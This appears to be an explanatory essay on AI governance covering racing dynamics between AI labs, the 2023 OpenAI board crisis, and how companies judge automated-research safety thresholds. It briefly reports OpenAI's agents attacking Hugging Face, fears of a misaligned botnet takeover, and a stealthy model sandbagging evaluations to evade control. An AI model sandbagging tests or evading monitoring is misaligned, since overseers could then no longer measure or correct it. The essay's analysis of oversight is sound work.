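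The company that wants to continue usually makes this estimate itself, from rumours, product releases and whatever its new recruits can properly tell it, so motivated reasoning can easily bias the result. Suppose the true figure is 50% and the company honestly believes it is 90%. It will continue at risks of up to 10%, five hundred times what society should accept. An outside reviewer who examined only the safety tests for Birch would miss the mistake.

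The example also assumes that a rival's catastrophe would destroy the company's equity as surely as its own would. That makes sense if the catastrophe brings down the whole economy, but in a smaller disaster, investors and courts might ruin only the company at fault. The company's limit would then stay at 1% whatever its rival did, because waiting would always save its equity. Holding companies responsible for their own disasters would therefore weaken their excuse for taking more risk because a rival does, though it can't help much if a disaster leaves nobody able to pay or collect damages.

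### When rivals respond to each other

The rival in the worked example behaves the same way whatever Birch's makers do, but real competitors react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will do no harm if it wins. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.

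The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the team behind gets nothing from losing, so it will sacrifice almost all safety to win. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level at 0.3 or below, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. The other team then values losing at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it would gain no more by overtaking, because it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. With both teams' skill unchanged, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

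The further ahead the leading team is, the more it can put into safety and still win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger can also grow when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

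The race model is very simple. It has one winner and no regulator, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down, though a safer AI system may be easier to sell. But the model does show a weakness in the 90% estimate, because a rival's recklessness may partly be a response to the company's own. If Birch's makers cut corners because they expect their rival to, they give the rival a reason to do so.

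The result about information also matters for transparency, because publishing how close each company is to the next breakthrough could speed up the race. Rosenbacke and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that companies disclose who can stop a training run without revealing what their models can do.

### OpenAI's rule for less careful rivals

OpenAI wrote the problem of rivals into its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has a clause on "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a company adds to what already exists in the world. If another developer creates or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

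1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning resembles the worked example. If a dangerous ability is already widely available, strict safeguards on one more model prevent less harm. The clause improves on that example by requiring OpenAI to confirm something a rival has already done rather than rely on a forecast. The public acknowledgement also gives critics a chance to object.

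However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the first condition, and the third ties its standards to those of its least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale and the rival's score 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 if it judged that the overall risk would barely rise. If the rival later dropped to 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. It would still be the more careful company, but its safeguards would have fallen from 10 to 3. Several companies could also each add an amount of risk that seems negligible on its own, even if the total is not.

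Rivals also matter in OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The three conditions do not apply to that step, so a rival's carelessness could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

The clause covers all of the framework's main risk categories, but it is hardest to apply to AI self-improvement. Anyone with an account can test a rival's released model, but rigorously confirming how the rival uses AI to train its next model would require access to its laboratory.

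### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI was increasingly able to build its next generation. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

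He proposed three steps rather than a halt to training. The first was to give outside evaluators lasting access to each company, close to what an employee has, and Anthropic committed to this alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

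Other leaders quickly agreed. Gupta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development* that Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Altman also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk of SpaceX replied "Dario is right," according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right but said the details still needed work. President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China. Five days after the essay, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended it against Trump.

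These statements can be read as a sincere account of a coordination problem. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but a company that slowed down alone could lose its position without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the leaders at their word and argue that companies acting in good faith can together move faster than any of them thinks wise, and that investors who have bet on speed make it harder to stop.

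On a less charitable reading, the problem gives companies a convenient reason to continue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that the company could revise those proposals once they got in its way.

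Anthropic's refusal to slow down unilaterally can't settle the matter, because we would expect it under either reading. The steps that companies take alone, and what they give up by taking them, are better evidence. Admitting evaluators exposes Anthropic to embarrassment but does not by itself slow its training of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, it has sometimes accepted real losses without waiting for its rivals. He believes that being ahead helps Anthropic persuade others to be careful, but concedes that it also accelerates the whole field.

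The race model suggests that a company with a comfortable lead has the weakest excuse for accepting risk, because it can give up some of that lead to work on safety and still win. It is doubtful that Anthropic had such a lead in the autumn, given the trouble with its models in the third quarter. A person who cites competition to justify a risk could also be entirely sincere and still be engaged in motivated reasoning.

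Amodei goes further in his November essay than in the first, proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and Anthropic has removed an earlier commitment to pause from its policy. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

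In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei is more confident about what companies and governments can achieve with an extra year or two. They disagree partly about how hard alignment is, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a financial interest in the more optimistic answer.

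A company that says competition forces it to accept more risk could make that claim easier to test by publishing how much it would slow down if named competitors did the same, and how each would check the others. If the competitors accepted and the company still refused to slow down, competition would no longer explain its decision.

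## What did the 2023 OpenAI board crisis show?

OpenAI's founders anticipated commercial pressure, and the company's leaders later put its business under a board with no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023 that board used its strongest power and fired Altman, the chief executive. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

### A board with no duty to investors

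OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its leaders realised that it could not afford the computing power that advanced models needed, so in 2019 they created a for-profit company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control by owning the entity that governed the for-profit company, as Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). The nonprofit's directors had to put its mission of safe AI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' profits. A cap limited what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, but had no vote on the board.

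The board had six members. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Brockman its president and Ilya Sutskever its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET, a Georgetown research centre. The three independents would have a majority if Sutskever voted with them.

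### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) published the board's explanation for firing Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The statement included no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, nobody else in management had known in advance, and Microsoft found out about a minute before the public did.

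The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he quit the company that day. Three senior researchers also left, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, so the departures were not limited to people who sold products. One of the three, Aleksander Madry, led a team that evaluated risks from AI.

By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board was considering Altman's return under pressure from investors and employees. That weekend the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that practical obstacles quickly ended the talks, and that the other directors had been more open to a merger than he was. Toner has publicly disputed that, according to the Marketing AI Institute. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief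 executive in three days.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 or so employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

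The employees had money at stake too. TIME put OpenAI's value before the firing at more than $80 billion, and staff were waiting for a planned sale that would let them cash out some of their shares. If the company collapsed, their shares might be worth very little.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal that gave Altman and Brockman their jobs back but not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on as a director. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The staff letter had asked for Taylor by name. Years later, a lawyer questioned Altman in court about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial*, they included removing the old board and having Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, approve the new one.

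### The official review

The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. The board had the authority to fire him, but it had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. The lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and Altman then rejoined the board.

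OpenAI did not release the WilmerHale report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) points out. Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back. This resembles the ordinary audits in Gujarat, where the party with an interest in the result chose and paid the auditor. The findings could still be right, and they don't all favour Altman, since WilmerHale accepted that the old board had the authority to fire him and that its statement was accurate. Sutskever, who had reasons to be critical, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

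Toner and McCauley disagreed. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In a podcast interview later that year, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

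### What people said under oath

Much of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and several people involved in the firing had to testify.

Toner told the court that the firing had no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her describing a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, recalled the board's alarm that the company was releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Training runs are less visible than releases,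 so a board that isn't told about a release can hardly count on being told about a training run.

In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he had been considering for at least a year whether to propose Altman's removal, but had thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo to the three independent directors by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

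Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from someone else and he had not checked. In the memo, he suggested colleagues the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was.

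One episode concerned OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. In sworn testimony covered in Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati said that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip this review. Sutskever's memo described what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had eventually gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is therefore evidence about what Altman told her, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released a model without a safety review.

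Altman denied the accusations. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

Nearly every witness had some interest. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever's remaining stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a reason to go easy on Altman, the company's chief executive, which makes his criticism more believable.

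Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on the merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk had asked for $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the for-profit structure. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's nonprofit purpose and might have settled little about the board's decision to fire Altman.

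### The board's independence, on paper and in practice

The five independence tests give different results for the board's legal position and for what happened that week.

| Test | On paper | In November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The existing directors | The old board, in a deal with Altman, after staff had put forward names |
| Who pays it? | The independent directors held no shares | They had no money or computing power apart from the company's, which depended on Microsoft |
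| What does it see? | Whatever it asks for | Mostly what executives chose to tell it |
| Can it stop the work? | Yes, and it can fire the chief executive | It fired him, but the work could move to Microsoft |
| Who can remove it? | Only the board itself | Staff and investors, by threatening to leave |

Even before the crisis, the directors' seats were less secure than they looked. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported removing her from the board.

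The directors who owned no shares still had other interests. D'Angelo's company was developing Poe, a chat service that Fan and Nguyen consider a competitor to OpenAI, though D'Angelo does not. They also worry about Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, because a major funder associated with it had close links to Anthropic. These are fair concerns to raise about any approver. But Fan and Nguyen offer little evidence that such ties changed anyone's vote, and Sutskever, who started the process, had a large financial stake in OpenAI's success.

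The board's most damaging weakness was its poor access to information. The directors suspected that the chief executive was misleading them, but the people who could confirm this worked under him. Caputo found a similar problem in the safety procedures OpenAI adopted afterwards, under which the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group that the board relied on for warnings.

### Could a better board have won?

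One view of the crisis is that no board can overrule a company whose staff and investors are free to leave. Fan and Nguyen come close to this view, arguing that the backlash forced the board to reverse its decision and left it unable to act independently. They attribute the backlash to fears of instability rather than concern for safety.

An AI company depends heavily on its researchers and its computing power. Microsoft supplied the computing power and was offering to hire the researchers, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI within its own business. The directors would then have had legal control of a company with few employees.

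Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the board's duty was to humanity, not to the company's survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure the board wasn't facing them.

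But if the board had destroyed OpenAI, the same people would probably have continued its work at Microsoft, under directors with no comparable duty to humanity. So even a board that cared nothing for money could have had good reason to give in. An AI company faces the same problem whenever a rival would do the work if it stopped, although in this case the rival would have consisted of OpenAI's own staff.

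Another view is that this particular board lost because it prepared badly and explained its decision poorly. It asked 700 people to accept the loss of their chief executive but gave them only one sentence of explanation, about candour. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, even though he had worked with them for years.

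Murati's response is the best evidence for this view. She had supplied much of the material against Altman, and she testified that he had been deceptive and had undermined her. Yet she wanted him to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and feared that the company would fall apart. If the board couldn't keep the support of its main source, whom it had just made chief executive, it was unlikely to persuade people who had never seen the evidence.

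The board prepared badly partly because its position was weak. Interviewing the people named in the memo would have tested its claims, but it might also have alerted Altman. WilmerHale's later inquiry took three months, with the company's full cooperation. The old board could have hired such a firm before firing Altman, but it would have had trouble keeping a three-month investigation secret from him. A director with a separate budget and regular private access to staff would have had less need to choose between secrecy and care.

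The board's mistakes explain why it lost in five days, but a better-prepared board might still have lost. If it had given specific reasons, checked its evidence and warned Microsoft, it might have persuaded enough people to wait for an inquiry, but Altman's supporters might also have had longer to organise. The employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety, so a clearer version of that argument might not have persuaded them. The letter alone doesn't show how much of their support for Altman came from loyalty, their shares, agreement with his plans, or fear of losing the company.

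Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. That could help directors get better information, but it wouldn't by itself have saved the 2023 board, which lost despite already having more legal power than any committee.

### Was it about safety at all?

WilmerHale's findings contradict the simplest version of the popular view that the crisis was a fight between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry, and the evidence from the trial mostly supports the firm. Toner spoke of honesty and resistance to oversight. The parts of Sutskever's memo that the lawyers discussed with him are largely about how Altman treated other executives. In this testimony, neither of them identified a dangerous model that the directors were trying to stop.

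Still, a board can't easily separate trust from safety when it relies on the chief executive to learn whether the company has followed its safety rules. If Toner's account of the inaccurate information is right, the directors couldn't have known whether they had a safety problem. WilmerHale's conclusion concerned why the board acted, and OpenAI's summary doesn't address whether Altman described the safety processes accurately, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on a board's approval.

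### The board was not approving a training run

The crisis is only indirect evidence about what would happen if a board refused to approve the training of a new model. Nobody had asked OpenAI's directors for such approval, and they did not try to stop a model from being trained.

Refusing to approve a training run should in some ways be easier than firing a chief executive. A postponement leaves the chief executive and the staff in their jobs and the existing products on sale. The board can give a technical reason, such as a failed security test, and can lift the refusal once engineers fix the problem. Few employees would be likely to resign over a three-month delay. If the 2023 board had ordered OpenAI to postpone a training run instead of firing Sam Altman, the company might have complied.

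In other ways, refusing a training run would be harder than firing Altman was. The directors would first have to know that there was a decision to make. Refusing a run also directly threatens future revenue, whereas firing Altman didn't cancel any of OpenAI's projects. And the chief executive would still control the staff, the budget and most of the information the board receives, and could ask for approval again a month later.

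Staff may also have less power over a board in future. If AI agents do most of the research, a walkout would harm the company less, and a board could more easily survive one. But employees who wanted to stop a dangerous training run would lose the same leverage, and whoever supplied the computing power would have even more influence.

The new board fixed some of the old one's weaknesses. In March 2024 it strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and it later added a safety and security committee. Investors concluded instead that the nonprofit board should lose control of the company. In October 2024, before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, they provided $6.6 billion on terms that let them take the money back or change the valuation if the board still had control after two years.

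## Who measures whether a safety threshold has been crossed?

OpenAI's former directors could not refuse something they had never heard about. A safety framework should help with this, because it requires the company to strengthen its safeguards or stop work once a model reaches a capability threshold. But the developer itself usually determines whether the model has reached the threshold. If Birch's developer decides that its hacking score falls just short of "Critical", the safety advisory group has nothing to recommend, and nobody asks the executives for approval.

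The first conflict of interest arises before any approval, when a team measures whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. It is harder to spot than the later ones because a team that interprets an unclear result as below the threshold records only a measurement, whereas an executive who overrules a safety team leaves a record of the disagreement.

### Three companies' thresholds for AI-driven research

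OpenAI set its thresholds in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two tests in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, and the wording in the table follows the September 2025 version.

| Threshold | Test of ability | Test of speed |
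|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | A model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Two years of progress at the baseline pace in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain |
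| Google DeepMind | A model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's "Critical" level and Anthropic's threshold each have two tests, and meeting either one is enough. OpenAI's speed test is much stricter than Anthropic's. A lab that improved its models at three times the old pace would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but it could keep that pace for years without meeting OpenAI's speed test.

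The companies also attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. At OpenAI, a "High" finding requires stronger security, and a "Critical" finding requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans closer monitoring, security research and alignment checks once it crosses its threshold, but no automatic halt. OpenAI therefore has a much stronger reason to avoid finding that it has crossed its own threshold.

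Anthropic's policy also distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity. Suppose a project takes a year, with six months of staff work and six months of waiting for experiments. If AI doubles the staff's productivity, the project takes nine months, so the pace rises by only a third. To double the pace, AI would have to cut the six months of staff work to zero. A survey in which researchers say AI has made them twice as productive therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

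### Three generations before OpenAI has an answer

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models. At the "Critical" speed, a step of that size would take about four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI doesn't define "several months". If it means three months, the company could train three more generations of models before confirming that the first fast one was part of a trend. At the 2024 pace, that much progress would have taken about 15 months. If it means six months, the company could train six. The models that worried OpenAI would already have helped build their successors by the time it had to halt development.

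The word "sustainably" is also open to interpretation. If two generations took four weeks each and a chip shortage delayed the third to seven weeks, the company could reasonably argue that the pace had not been sustained.

OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. The alternative test, a leading indicator, is whether OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent. Such an agent would put OpenAI at "Critical" immediately, regardless of the pace of progress. But OpenAI sets no score for "superhuman", and the models' skills are uneven. An agent might write better research code than anyone at the company and still choose poor research directions. Evaluators could then disagree about whether it is superhuman without misreading the rule.

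In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that some tests can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't establish that it has, and that the final determination reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Relying on judgement is sensible, because a rigid rule would fail the first time a test turned out to be faulty. But the ambiguity also makes motivated reasoning easy for a self-interested evaluator.

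### How Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met"

In May 2026, METR reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and noted that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that it had not published.

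In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about eleven days of progress at the pace before the speedup.

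In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The August statement was therefore probably true, but it described the number in the most reassuring way, and nobody without the private report could have known how close the number was to the threshold.

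Then came the stock market listing. Anthropic revised one paragraph of its prospectus twice in about two weeks, and Zinner compares the versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to notice one in time before. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
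- On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

The day before the last revision, Anthropic published its test results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Anthropic's policy lets it act on a doubling it observes or expects. This avoids the delay in OpenAI's speed test but makes the finding depend on forecasts. METR saw some of those forecasts but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

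The published data alone could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's calculation, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, so analysts could reasonably put Anthropic above or below 2. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold.

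How close Anthropic is to its threshold also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. Its policy counts the whole acceleration as long as AI plausibly explains a substantial part. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, rather than 1.9 times, so counting only AI's share would leave the company further below its threshold.

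A conflict of interest can also give a developer a reason to say that a threshold has been crossed. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-2* (2026), the company was preparing to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Some investors might pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), on the 2 November version, acknowledges the sceptics' view that such a claim could be a sales pitch. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose the finding. Two days after the November determination, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company trying to impress investors would probably have publicised it more.

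Anthropic can also change the threshold itself. It issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company was considering further changes to keep humans in control of frontier development. Revisions can make a rule stricter, and definitions written before there was much evidence will often need correcting. Still, a threshold constrains a company less if the company can rewrite it as it gets close.

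### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

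The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, gave an interview that seemed to suggest the opposite. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both accounts could be right. Suppose the easy improvements had run out and progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate. If AI made up the difference, it would be a major factor in the lab's gains even though the index rose no faster than before. More frequent releases don't require faster progress either, since a lab that releases a model every two months instead of every four, with half the improvement each time, advances at the same rate. The situation may also have changed between the October report and the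 interview.

The explanation for Argon is harder to reconcile with the interview. If Kavukcuoglu was including Argon among the recent gains, the lab first attributed the result to computing power and organisation, then partly to AI. Outsiders would need the data behind the index to know which account is better.

The example of the missing half also shows a gap in the thresholds. A lab could hand over much of the work of building its next model, and come to depend on AI for half of its progress, without moving any faster than it used to. It would not meet Google DeepMind's speed test. It would not meet Anthropic's either, because Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without AI.

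### Tests that take longer than a generation

Better tests would leave less to judgement, but Kinniment and colleagues found that good ones are becoming harder to make. By November, public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, provided the answers were easy to check. To time such a task, METR has to find a suitable expert and pay for more than three working days. The length of task that models can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, timing one person on one task would take nearly seven working weeks a year later, longer than it would take to develop a generation of models at OpenAI's "Critical" speed.

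The abilities that matter most for fully automating research, such as choosing a good research question, are also the hardest to score. Evaluators who test only tasks with clear answers may overestimate how close AI is to replacing researchers, but if they wait for a reliable test of research judgement, they may find out too late.

The model might also distort the result. The top tier for loss of control in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control. Such a model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on the test for that tier. Under the Preparedness Framework, evaluators should find a way around sandbagging or, failing that, assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. This limit is a good safeguard against a deceptive model, but the developer still chooses how cautious to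 make it.

### The dispute over a common yardstick

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

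Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability. To calculate perplexity, an evaluator takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, and divides 1 by the result. If a model gave the first correct word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step.

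Perplexity is attractive because it leaves little to argue about. Two evaluators with the same model and the same unseen text should get the same number, without a panel of experts having to decide what "superhuman" means. Engineers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies to use more reinforcement learning.

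The last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its agents this way, and Christiano and others worry most about this stage of training. A developer could also game the limit without much difficulty by adding a little noise to the probabilities its model outputs, which would raise the perplexity and make the model look weaker without reducing its abilities. An evaluator with full access to the model might catch this, but one who received only the perplexity figure would not.

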